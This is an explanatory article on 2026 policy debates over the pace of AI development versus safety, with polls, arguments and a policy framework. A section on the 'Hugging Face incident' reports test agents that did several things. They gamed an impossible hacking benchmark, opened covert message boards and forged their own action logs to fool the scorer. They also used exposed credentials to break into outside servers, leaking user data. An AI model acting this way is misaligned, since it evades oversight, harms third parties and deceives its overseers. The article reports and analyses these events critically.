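# Trade-offs between rapid AI progress and safety in AI development policy

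## Speed and safety in AI development: terms and recent events

Governments and companies that develop or regulate artificial intelligence (AI) have to decide how fast it should advance. More capable systems could bring better medicine, faster science and higher incomes, and delay would postpone those gains. The same systems could also do great harm, and researchers are still developing methods to make them safe. A trade-off arises when safety work takes money, staff, computing power or time that would otherwise go into capability, or when a developer must hold a system back to make it safe. People disagree about how large that trade-off is. Some want to go as fast as possible, and some think good engineering can deliver both speed and safety. Others want to slow development of the most advanced systems, or stop building them until developers can show they are safe.

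The dispute is mostly about the frontier, which means the most capable AI models at a given time and the companies that build them. In 2026 those companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI.

### How companies build frontier models

A frontier model is a neural network, which is a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values called weights. In the first stage of training, the network predicts the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing and code, and the training software slightly adjusts the weights after each error. In a second stage, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as fixing a program, an automated scorer grades each attempt, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Engineers test the finished model before deciding whether to release it. Many models now work as agents,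 carrying out long tasks by running commands on a computer. During training and testing, that computer is usually a sandbox, an isolated machine that limits what the commands can reach.

A well-known weakness of reinforcement learning is that training strengthens any behavior that earns a model a high score, including behavior nobody intended. Researchers call the result reward hacking. It is one of the problems that alignment research tries to solve in order to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

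AI development and safety research both depend on compute, the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI models. The same chips can train the next model, run safety experiments on the present one or answer customers' requests, but time spent on one use is unavailable for the others. Compute is short enough to have concerned the White House. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* cites a Wall Street Journal report that White House officials had asked Anthropic not to widen access to its model Mythos. They feared that malicious users would gain access to the model's hacking abilities, and they also doubted that Anthropic had enough compute to serve more customers and the government at once.

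Safety work draws on the same supply. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) quotes a September post in which Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded that "interventions like safety cases and monitoring have significant costs". A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. The alignment tax is the usual name for the capability a system loses, and the extra compute, money or time it needs, because of a safety technique.

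Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems, a use of compute that could change the pace of all the others. AI models already help write the code and run the experiments behind their successors. In the mild form, human researchers direct the work and get more of it done. In the strong form, each generation of models builds a better one without human direction, and the time between generations could become much shorter than people need to test and understand a new system. It is uncertain whether or how soon the strong form will arrive, but much of the argument about slowing AI development concerns it.

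### Four kinds of speed

People who say that AI is moving too fast or too slowly may mean any of four things: how quickly the best models become more capable, how quickly companies release them to the public, how quickly organizations adopt them, or how quickly AI speeds up AI research. Hospitals, firms and schools can take years to make use of a model that anyone can buy.

A policy can slow one of these without slowing the others. When the White House asked Anthropic to limit access to Mythos, the request slowed release but left the company free to train a stronger model. A rule that a doctor must sign off on every AI diagnosis would slow adoption but have little effect on AI laboratories. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested an international speed limit on models that can improve themselves, which is aimed at AI-driven research. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*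 (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute mentioned limits on the electricity and water that data centres use. Such limits are broader and could slow all four at once, because the same data centres train models and serve customers.

The kind of speed that matters depends on the harm in question. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot correct it in time. In the worst case, people lose the ability to correct such systems at all. This danger can begin during training, before anyone outside the company has used the model. Misuse means that a person uses a system to do harm, such as breaking into a network or making a biological weapon, though the system itself may work as designed. Misuse requires access, so the timing of release matters a good deal. Social disruption can occur even when users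 act lawfully and each system does what its user asks. If millions of people adopt AI faster than workers, courts and schools can adjust, the losses may be severe.

### The Hugging Face incident

An open letter called for a pause in AI development as early as 2023. US policy moved the other way in January 2025, when President Donald Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI on his first day back in office. He partly reversed course on 2 June 2026 with an order that, as PPC Land reported, set up a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models before release. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed the change but complained that the administration was rebuilding what it had hastily torn down, according to O'Brien (2026). The same week, Jack Clark and Marina Favaro of Anthropic proposed a form of coordination in which AI companies could verify that their rivals had slowed or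 stopped development. They argued that a pause would let alignment research and social institutions catch up, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

Then, in July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the records.

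OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each task gives an agent software with a particular flaw, which the agent must use to retrieve a hidden string, the "flag". Some of the tasks turned out to be impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

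OpenAI had meant to keep its AI agents from communicating with each other or accessing the internet, but it let them install software through a shared package server. On 8 July, an agent stuck on its task left a request for help on that server, encoded in directory names that other agents could read. About 1,200 agents eventually used the server as a message board, and METR counted more than 70,000 messages and files on it in less than a week.

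Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task without solving it. They had also read the published description of ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag, so hundreds of them looked for a way to fool that check. Some tampered with the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained small successful forgeries. Others attacked Hugging Face, hoping to find other runs of the test and learn from them how the scorer worked. On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. By the next afternoon agents were running their own commands on the company's servers, and about 700 took part in the attack before it ended on 13 July. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how agents obtained the flag, so the break-in could not have raised their scores.

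OpenAI staff discovered the intrusion after an alert on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had cut the agents off. By then, agents had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

What the incident proves about loss of control is debatable. The agents were pursuing a test result under reduced safeguards, and METR found that whenever their written reasoning explained the forgeries, the target was the automated scorer, never a human overseer. But their reasoning also shows that they recognised the attack was outside their assignment and went ahead anyway. METR did not examine how training had produced this behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also had to use AI agents that it described as often unreliable for much of the reading, so its finer percentages are less reliable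 than its overall account.

An ordinary organisational failure was part of the cause. In late May, an OpenAI team had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp what that meant. They rebuilt the package server, incidentally erasing an earlier message board, and testing resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew attention to these missed signals. Supporters of faster development can fairly say that better security would have prevented the attack without any slowdown, while those who favour slowing can answer that a company in less of a hurry might have understood the warnings in May. A rule about public release would not have helped much, since OpenAI never intended to release the model that drove the attack.

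OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", delayed some of its frontier training, and committed significantly more compute to monitoring its models' written reasoning. Altman, until then a leading advocate of acceleration, said on a podcast that AI development might need pacing to allow "enough time for society to harden" against new capabilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

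### The employees' letter and the September split

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signatories included senior executives such as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the Anthropic co-founders Jack Clark and Chris Olah. The newsletter writer thezvi reprinted the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and counted 1,224 signatures by the following day.

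The signatories cited the companies' own belief that they could be close to automating AI research. They argued that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to slow the whole frontier on purpose. According to Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. This request was narrower than press summaries suggested. Semafor, for example, described a petition for regulation to pace the frontier, but a person could sign the letter and still oppose any slowdown today, which may help explain why OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had already taken the opposing side, objecting that talk about AI had become "so filled with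 doom".

More incidents followed over the summer. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* reports that OpenAI admitted its agents had also used a German wiki as a covert message board, leaked images belonging to 53 ChatGPT users and entered a non-public Australian government health portal. In September an Anthropic researcher resigned and publicly warned about the danger to humanity. Within days Amodei published a detailed plan for slowing frontier development, and Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis backed a slowdown.

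Most of them were asking for pacing, which means deliberately slowing gains in frontier capability without stopping them. A halt stops frontier development for a fixed time or until some condition is met. Altman explicitly distinguished the two, saying that progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be".

Industry leaders then disagreed publicly. Zuckerberg said that each company already has the responsibility and incentive to train its models safely, and pointed to its legal liability for harm. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, said that market forces were enough and no new laws were needed. Both disputed the central premise of the employees' letter, that competition pushes companies to go faster than is safe. Aidan Gomez of the Canadian company Cohere had a different objection. Huamani and Chan reported that he feared a few powerful firms from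 one country would write the rules for everyone else. Satya Nadella of Microsoft shared some of that worry but also welcomed "deliberate pacing." The Trump administration wanted light rules and an American lead over China.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the president's preferred term for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

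- internal controls that track a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including its ability to assist cyber, biological or chemical attacks, and that keep it from entering computer systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who makes the same assessment
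- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives all the reports and sees that the company acts on them

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The first layer covers training as well as release, so as written it applies to the kind of internal testing that went wrong in July.

The accord has no legal force and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. None of the four layers limits how fast a company may increase capability, or requires it to stop if an auditor finds a serious fault. The text says that laws may eventually follow. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, presented it as proof that the companies were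 accepting responsibility. People who had spent September arguing over a slowdown could all sign the accord because it does not settle whether to slow down.

### The questions in dispute

The positions part on six questions:

- How much do people lose for each month or year that more capable AI arrives later, and how much risk would justify avoiding that loss?
- What do the available safety techniques cost in capability, compute and time?
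- Would extra time make AI safer, or would developers and governments waste it?
- Does a company or country that slows down give up its lead, meaning the time a rival would need to reach its present capability?
- Could governments and companies actually halt frontier development if a catastrophe threatened?
- How fast can workers, institutions and states absorb the changes that AI brings?

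## Four criteria for judging AI policy

Two governments could give the same answers to all six of these questions and still choose different policies, because one cares more about early benefits and the other about avoiding disaster. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) proposed a way to assess policies despite such differences. They wrote the first version in 2016, while at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. They assumed, without arguing for it, that superintelligence (general AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive abilities) might arrive this century, and asked what properties a good policy would then have. By policy they meant the plans of companies and research funders as well as those of governments.

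### The vector field method

A vector field assigns an arrow to every point in a space, as a wind map shows the direction and strength of the wind at each place. Here each point is a view about what policy should value, and the arrow shows how the prospect of superintelligence should change that view. This approach does not prescribe a starting view or rank complete policies.

The paper's example is economic equality. Let *X* be the emphasis that a person thinks governments should give to equality today, and let *Y* be the special circumstances that superintelligence would create. The aim is to find a function *f* that turns *X* into the emphasis the same person should favour under *Y*. The function might add a fixed amount to everyone's *X*, in which case a socialist and a libertarian would still disagree about equality, but both would have moved in the same direction. It might also be more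 complicated, if some kinds of inequality stopped mattering and others mattered more.

The method is useful only if the changes follow a pattern. If every ideology needed its own unrelated adjustment, *f* would be, in the paper's words, "nothing more than a lookup table". The paper also excludes advice that nobody would want everyone to follow. For instance, superintelligence might give each of two rivals a stronger reason to harm the other, but neither would welcome a general rule in favour of attacking. For the same reason, the paper could not recommend "race harder", even if racing benefited a single country.

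### The four efficiency criteria

The four criteria grouped under efficiency, which concerns the total size of the benefits, bear most directly on speed and safety. The other groups are allocation (who gets the benefits and the power), population (the treatment and number of digital minds) and process (how governing bodies make decisions).

The paper bases its criterion of "expeditious progress" on the size of the technological opportunity. Superintelligence could do almost all human work, including research, so the economy could grow much further and faster than normal. Health and lifespan could also improve enormously. The larger these potential gains, the more people lose if they never get them. Policies should therefore "lead with high probability to the eventual development of safe superintelligence" and to its use in "tapping novel sources of wealth". The criterion also includes "speedy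 AI progress", with beneficial products "made widely available in a timely fashion".

Someone who cares mainly about future generations can wait for advanced AI, while someone who cares about people alive today has more reason to hurry, especially if it could end death from ageing. But the paper notes that people who heavily discount their later years might prefer to postpone superintelligence until they are close to death, because its arrival could temporarily raise risk. Bostrom returned to this timing problem in a 2026 paper.

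The "AI safety" criterion follows from the danger that superintelligence could destroy humanity, a risk the paper considers plausibly not very small. It calls for techniques "to ensure that superintelligent AI behaves as intended" that developers can apply "without excessive cost, delay, or performance penalty". It also calls for conditions that encourage the use of the best techniques and "a generally cautious approach". A low alignment tax is thus part of the criterion. If a policy relied on a technique that made a model safe but doubled the cost of running it, that would count against the policy even for someone with no interest in speed, since a developer under pressure might leave the technique out. The paper does not say how large a cost would be excessive.

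Stabilisation readiness, which the paper calls "conditional stabilization", is the standing ability to halt or restrict development if catastrophe threatens. It is meant for cases where states or companies fail to cooperate even though survival depends on it. Superintelligence might help someone invent a cheap weapon capable of destroying humanity, which no country could contain alone. Developers racing to be first might also cut safety research, refuse to wait for tests and avoid control methods that use a lot of compute. If "catastrophic global coordination failure" would follow without "drastic stabilizing measures", the criterion is that "the requisite stabilization is undertaken in time to avert catastrophe". The paper says this might require intensive global surveillance, strict suppression of dangerous technology and knowledge, or a singleton, which is a world order with a single highest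 decision-making body that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. The criterion supports drastic measures only when such a catastrophe is in prospect.

Finally, the authors ask for "non-turbulence", or an orderly transition, because the speed and scale of change would strain existing institutions. Agreements might weaken, legislators might rush through bad rules, and good ones might become outdated. International institutions would have the most trouble, since countries usually take years or decades to develop and implement new norms. The authors prefer a path that "avoids excessive efficiency losses from chaos and conflict", in which governments keep order, adjust to new conditions and "mitigate socially disruptive impacts", though these impacts are hard to measure.

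### Where the criteria support each other and where they conflict

A cheap and reliable safety technique helps with all four criteria. Developers can use it without falling behind, so progress continues and rivals have less reason to cut corners. Fewer accidents then disturb the transition. Stabilisation readiness can also help progress, since a government confident that it could stop development in time can let it go further. Orderly politics makes readiness easier to maintain, because states that trust their treaties can act together quickly.

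Faster growth might help pay for an orderly transition. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if the world economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, 5% of its annual output could give every person $40,000 a year. But workers would need help while the economy was still growing, before most of that money arrived.

The criteria can also conflict. Another month of testing makes a model safer but delays its benefits by a month. Rapid progress gives courts, schools and workers less time to adjust. An emergency halt might prevent a catastrophe but cause severe disruption if hospitals and banks relied on the data centres that had to close.

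The process criterion addresses one of these conflicts directly. Under this criterion, governments should be able to make and carry out decisions quickly or, failing that, moderate the pace of AI development so that slower decision-making can keep up. A government that cannot speed up its own procedures therefore has a reason to want the ability to pace AI.

### A compute registry as a test case

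Suppose a government required anyone operating more than 10,000 advanced AI chips to register them. Operators would report where the chips were, who owned them and which customers used them for very large training runs. Inspectors would check the reports but would have no power to stop a run, though the legislature could grant that power in an emergency.

The registry would slow progress very little. Companies would have some paperwork and some worry about trade secrets, but they could train the same models on nearly the same schedule. The registry would also do little for safety directly. Inspectors might learn that a company was using 50,000 chips without learning anything about whether the resulting model pursued its developers' goals. But if companies knew that inspectors would notice a rival's secret training run, they would have less reason to rush out of fear, which could improve safety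 indirectly.

The main gain would be in stabilisation readiness. A government that decided on a halt would know on the first day which sites to contact, instead of spending weeks looking for them. It would still need legal and technical means to stop the work, and it would know nothing about chips abroad. The effects on an orderly transition would be mixed. Electricity planners would get earlier notice of demand, and officials could target a halt at AI training while sparing ordinary computing. But some operators might move their chips to another country to avoid registration.

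The registry looks worthwhile on efficiency alone. The allocation criteria reveal a drawback, because a government could use the same list to choose which facilities to seize or which companies to threaten. Adding a remote off switch to every registered chip would further improve readiness, but it would also give the government more power and hackers a tempting target. A country with no AI rules and one that already licensed training runs could both have reasons to create the registry under these criteria, but the vector field method would not settle whether either should add the switch.

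The same criteria apply to real policies. The internal controls and outside audits in the White House Accord of September 2026 may improve safety without slowing progress much. The accord adds almost nothing to stabilisation readiness because it gives nobody the power to order a stop.

### Objections and replies

The paper doesn't assign weights to its criteria, so two people can accept every direction in its vector field and still disagree about whether to slow down. Suppose a person gives safety a weight of *s* and speed a weight of *p*, and the prospect of superintelligence multiplies these by *a* and *b* respectively. The paper offers reasons to think that *a* and *b* are both greater than 1, but it doesn't estimate the ratio *a*/*b*, which determines whether the person should now accept a longer delay for the same gain in safety.

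One possible defense is that the paper leaves this open on purpose, to stay fairly neutral between moral and political views, and leaves concrete proposals suited to particular actors for others to develop. Weights are also unnecessary when one policy does at least as well as another on every criterion. A safety test that takes two weeks is better than an equally reliable one that takes two months, whatever anyone thinks about speed. This defense is sound, but most of the policies in dispute in 2026 gain on one criterion by losing on another.

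A second difficulty is that the criteria overlap. "Expeditious progress" includes the word "safe", and "AI safety" includes a limit on delay. An official who scored each policy on each criterion and added up the scores would count the delay from a slow safety technique twice. The list is presented as an incomplete set of desirable qualities, though. The overlap makes the total of the four scores nearly meaningless, but it does little harm if people use the list to check what they have overlooked.

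Some people may reject the criterion of eventually reaching superintelligence. Common Dreams reported that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had proposed a complete ban on superintelligence, and that more than two-thirds of roughly 1,300 likely voters polled by Data for Progress agreed with the proposal. However, their bill would ban systems that can both surpass human cognition and resist attempts to shut them down. Some of its supporters might accept a system that people could reliably control, which is the only kind the paper recommends.

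The hardest problem is that a government able to suppress dangerous research in an emergency could also suppress its opponents, and the officials who hold the power would help decide what counts as an emergency. Bostrom and colleagues warn that automated surveillance could let a regime survive without wide support and control its citizens more closely, and one of their allocation criteria is that power should not become unnecessarily concentrated. Yet they also suggest that it might help to favour a path that gives one actor a decisive strategic advantage, which that actor could use to stabilise the world. Elsewhere they observe that whoever held such an advantage might determine the whole future.

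They do have the milder option of gradually strengthening existing international institutions and habits of cooperation. A defender could add that several countries or agencies should have to agree before anyone can order a halt. This would make abuse harder but slow the response.

Public trust in the likely holders of such power is low. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 39% of US adults trust neither main party to do a good job on AI. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

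### What weights the public would choose

The four criteria come without set weights, and opinion surveys are one place to look for them. The best-known question comes from a 2025 survey of US adults by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports that 80% said the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI capabilities developed more slowly. Only 9% wanted the fastest possible development even if it meant reducing those rules, and 11% were unsure. The majority included 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans. In the same survey, 79% of respondents also said it was important for the US to have more advanced AI than other countries.

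The 80% figure overstates the agreement. Gallup did not ask which rules people had in mind, and its pairing of AI safety with data security may have drawn support from people thinking of their personal privacy. Gallup also asked about keeping rules, whereas Demand Progress' *AI Safety Toplines* (2025) reports a poll that offered 2,000 adults a choice between more government oversight with slower progress and less oversight with faster progress. In that poll, 54% chose oversight, 23% chose speed and 23% were unsure. Part of the gap may come from differences between the samples, but people can also want safe AI without wanting more government oversight.

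Newer polls show the same sensitivity to wording. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% supported and 9% opposed requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". The question left out who would set the standards. In Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), 59% favoured strict regulation because of AI's risks, while 25% favoured minimal regulation to promote innovation.

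In the AP-NORC poll that Labow describes, which surveyed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September 2026, 64% said AI was developing too quickly and 8% said too slowly. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported 63% and 2% in February. If the two polls are comparable, the Hugging Face break-in and the industry's September quarrel hardly changed the share of people worried about the pace, though those people may have become more worried.

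AP-NORC also came closer than most pollsters to asking about several of the criteria at once. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same of protecting workers. About half said so of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. These answers suggest that the public cares almost as much about an orderly transition as about safety, and more about both than about speed. But respondents rated each aim separately, so they never had to choose between them.

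Competition with China makes the choice harder. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that most of the 2,702 registered voters surveyed in April preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. But *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) cites a September Politico poll in which respondents were split over whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind, even though 63% of them saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity.

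Support for stopping development altogether varies most, because it depends on the alternatives. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) gives Politico's result on a pause. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) and the Future of Life Institute's *Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025) give other figures, and both organisations favour stricter AI policy.

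| Source | Sample | Choice put to respondents | Share for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely voters, June 2026 | Ban more powerful systems, or set mandatory safety standards | 21% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | US adults, September 2026 | Stop until safety can be evaluated, as one of four options | 30% |
| Landymore, on the Politico poll | Over 2,000 adults, September 2026 | Whether AI is now advanced enough to justify an outright pause | 48% |
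| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely voters, June 2026 | Temporary ban, or no regulation | 63% |
| Future of Life Institute | US adults, 2025 | Support for an immediate pause until safety is proven | Just under two-thirds |

Many people choose a middle option when pollsters offer one. In the Quinnipiac poll, 47% wanted companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. A campaigner who cites two-thirds support for a pause is therefore counting many people who would probably settle for a slowdown.

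AI researchers have been more evenly divided than the public. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. It asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, if any change in speed affected all projects equally. About 35% preferred slower progress, 38% faster progress and 27% the current speed. Because the question ruled out any loss of ground to rivals, fear of falling behind China cannot explain the support for faster progress. The answers are three years old, though, and many researchers may have changed their minds since.

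None of these questions specifies how long the delay would be or how much risk it would remove. "Even if it slows down AI development" could mean a month or twenty years, and a person who would gladly wait a month for safer AI might refuse to wait twenty years for a cure. Pollsters would have to specify both the delay and the reduction in risk to find the weights that the four criteria lack.

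## The case for going as fast as possible

People who want AI to advance as fast as possible think delay would do serious harm and doubt that it would make AI much safer. In 2026 they include President Trump, his adviser David Sacks, and the chief executives Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Few of them want speed regardless of the danger. Huang told a conference in September that a company should pause if it finds its product unsafe, but that otherwise companies should "run as fast as they can", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*. These advocates object to letting a government or a group of rival companies force a company to slow down.

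Huang has an obvious commercial interest, since frontier developers buy Nvidia's chips. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) credits him with a large part in shaping White House policy on AI and China. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI #196* that Trump intervened to reinstate Huang when he lost his post in November. But the companies that asked for a slowdown also have commercial interests, so motive does little to settle which side is right.

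### Delay does harm

1. More capable AI would save lives and raise incomes.
2. A death for want of a treatment is as bad as a death in an accident.
3. Slowing development postpones these gains, perhaps for longer than anyone intends.
4. So a slowdown does harm, and its supporters must show that it prevents more harm than it causes.

Trump argues for speed on the grounds of prosperity. According to Basu, he vowed not to "stifle" a technology he expects to eclipse the Industrial Revolution. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a pseudonymous essay by wolajacy (2026), goes much further and argues that never building superintelligence would be worse than accepting a moderate risk that it destroys humanity.

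The essay also defends the third premise. It argues that AI progress in the short run depends on investment, which depends on momentum and market sentiment. A pause, it says, would frighten investors and probably bring on an "AI winter", a long period of scarce funding. Progress would then depend on the gradual improvement of computer chips, so a pause meant to last months could delay progress by years. The evidence is thin, because the essay relies on a chart in which progress stops looking exponential once investment is taken out, and on how badly investors reacted to Huang's troubles.

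Slowing frontier development would also leave existing models in use. Amodei, who favours pacing, said at the same September conference that companies were capturing "maybe only 5% or 10%" of the value the technology already offers. If that guess is roughly right, revenue could keep growing during a slowdown and investors would have less reason to withdraw. But patients whose cures depend on better models would still have to wait, and their number is the main unknown in any estimate of lives lost to delay.

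### A rival state would take the lead

1. The country with the most capable AI will gain a lasting military and economic advantage.
2. If the United States slows down, China will not.
3. The world would be worse off, or at least the United States would, if China led.
4. So the United States should not slow down.

Trump summed up this argument as "whoever wins with AI wins". *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he was answering reporters in Ireland on 13 September, just after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for a slowdown.

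Amodei agrees with much of the argument for full speed but rejects its conclusion. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes him as writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He still wants to pace development, which makes sense if the United States can give up some of its lead and stay ahead. The argument for full speed therefore also has to assume that the lead is too short for that.

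Lifland, who works at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, disputes the second premise. He and his colleagues want the US to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. This would test whether China would refuse, which Trump treats as a fact. If China insisted on racing, they would have the US resume as slowly as it could without losing.

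Rapid progress can also help a rival who steals the results. In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), an interview for the Dwarkesh Podcast, the head of the Alignment Research Center argues that companies should pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their model weights and research secrets. Otherwise, he says, China could steal a superintelligence while recursive self-improvement was still under way. Christiano recently joined OpenAI's board, but he was speaking for himself. His argument doesn't refute the case for staying ahead of China, but it means a company can extend its lead only if it can prevent such theft.

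### Early rules protect the companies already ahead

1. Nobody yet knows which dangers from AI will matter most, so rules written now will often address the wrong ones.
2. Large companies can afford to comply with such rules, and start-ups often cannot.
3. Governments find rules hard to repeal.
4. So early rules would entrench today's leaders and do little for safety.

The second premise has official backing. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, an executive order that Trump signed on 11 December 2025, criticizes "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" that is hardest on start-ups.

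Something like the first premise appears in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a discussion between Google DeepMind researcher Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. Patel headed it with a line from the conversation, "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." Erdil thinks it is too early to pause, but he doesn't advocate speed for its own sake, and he agreed with Kokotajlo that society needs a workable plan for superintelligence.

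Sacks was also suspicious of the slowdown itself. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that he asked why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down. Part of the reason is antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce. Any company may slow down alone, but Amodei had asked Washington for an antitrust waiver so that rivals could coordinate on safety. To a sceptic, a government-approved agreement among the leading companies to hold back their products looks like a cartel. Sacks's question does not address the employees' main worry, that a company slowing down alone would be overtaken.

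The record on repeal is mixed. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office, but his allies in Congress failed to block state AI laws in 2025. Legislators could also write rules that expire unless renewed, or that apply only to companies training the largest models. The argument is therefore much stronger against broad state laws that cover every small developer than against a narrow rule for a few frontier companies.

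### Developers learn safety by building

1. Developers discover many faults only when people use a system.
2. Customers abandon systems that misbehave, so developers have good reason to fix the faults they discover.
3. If development slows, developers discover and fix faults more slowly.
4. So slowing AI would slow progress on safety as well.

Zuckerberg makes the second premise explicit. "People won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them", he wrote in September, adding that Meta had delayed its own agent, Muse, over safety and security concerns without waiting for rivals to do the same. Huang called speed versus safe products "a false choice", and said at the signing of the White House Accord that "safety is how trust is earned".

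Both men's confidence that companies can correct themselves depends on the idea that safety has to be learned through use, though neither says so outright, because a company cannot pause to fix a fault it has not found. Meta's decision on Muse shows that a company may hold a product back voluntarily. It does not show that safety has to be learned through use, because Meta had its concerns before the release, without any help from customers.

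The argument also works only if people notice failures and survive them. OpenAI noticed the July attack on Hugging Face only after it was over, and no customer could have complained, because the agents were part of an internal test. According to a New York Times report that Basu cites, OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems.

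Future failures could be far worse. Christiano told Patel that, if nobody slows down, there is a one in three chance of a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. Nobody could count on learning from such a failure.

A defender of speed can reply that small failures will come first and make large ones less likely. The Hugging Face break-in is a fair example, since it did limited damage and led OpenAI to tighten its monitoring.

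This reply depends on AI improving gradually. Erdil and Kokotajlo discussed the alternative of a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems keep finding ways to do better AI research with the same chips, so that perhaps ten years of progress happens in six months. Erdil puts the chance of this in the next three years at 10–20%, and Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. If Erdil is right, companies will probably have time to learn from each generation of AI systems before a somewhat stronger one arrives. The two also discussed whether misalignment would slow recursive self-improvement, as it might if AI systems that cheat on their tasks are bad at research.

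The reply is reasonable, but even Erdil's figure leaves a 10–20% chance that progress will be too fast for this kind of learning. Gradual progress also wouldn't help much if a model behaved well while it was weak and caused trouble only once it was strong. And this kind of learning works only if companies act on small failures, whereas OpenAI had warning signs in May and continued testing.

### Two beliefs about catastrophe

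Some people favour speed because they think catastrophe is unlikely. Trump said in September that those asking for guardrails were "bringing up things that won't happen". *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation* (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, 2026) reports that Sacks and others accused the researcher Jacob Coxon of coordinating with nonprofit groups that want government controls. Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic spread the alarm that month, said he had acted alone. Even if the accusation were true, it would have no bearing on whether his warning was correct.

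Evidence about the technology could change these people's minds. Erdil, for instance, doubts that AI can speed up its own development without more chips, so a large, measured acceleration on a fixed supply of compute should move him toward Kokotajlo's view. Someone who trusts developers to keep control could be swayed by evidence that models resist correction more often as they become more capable.

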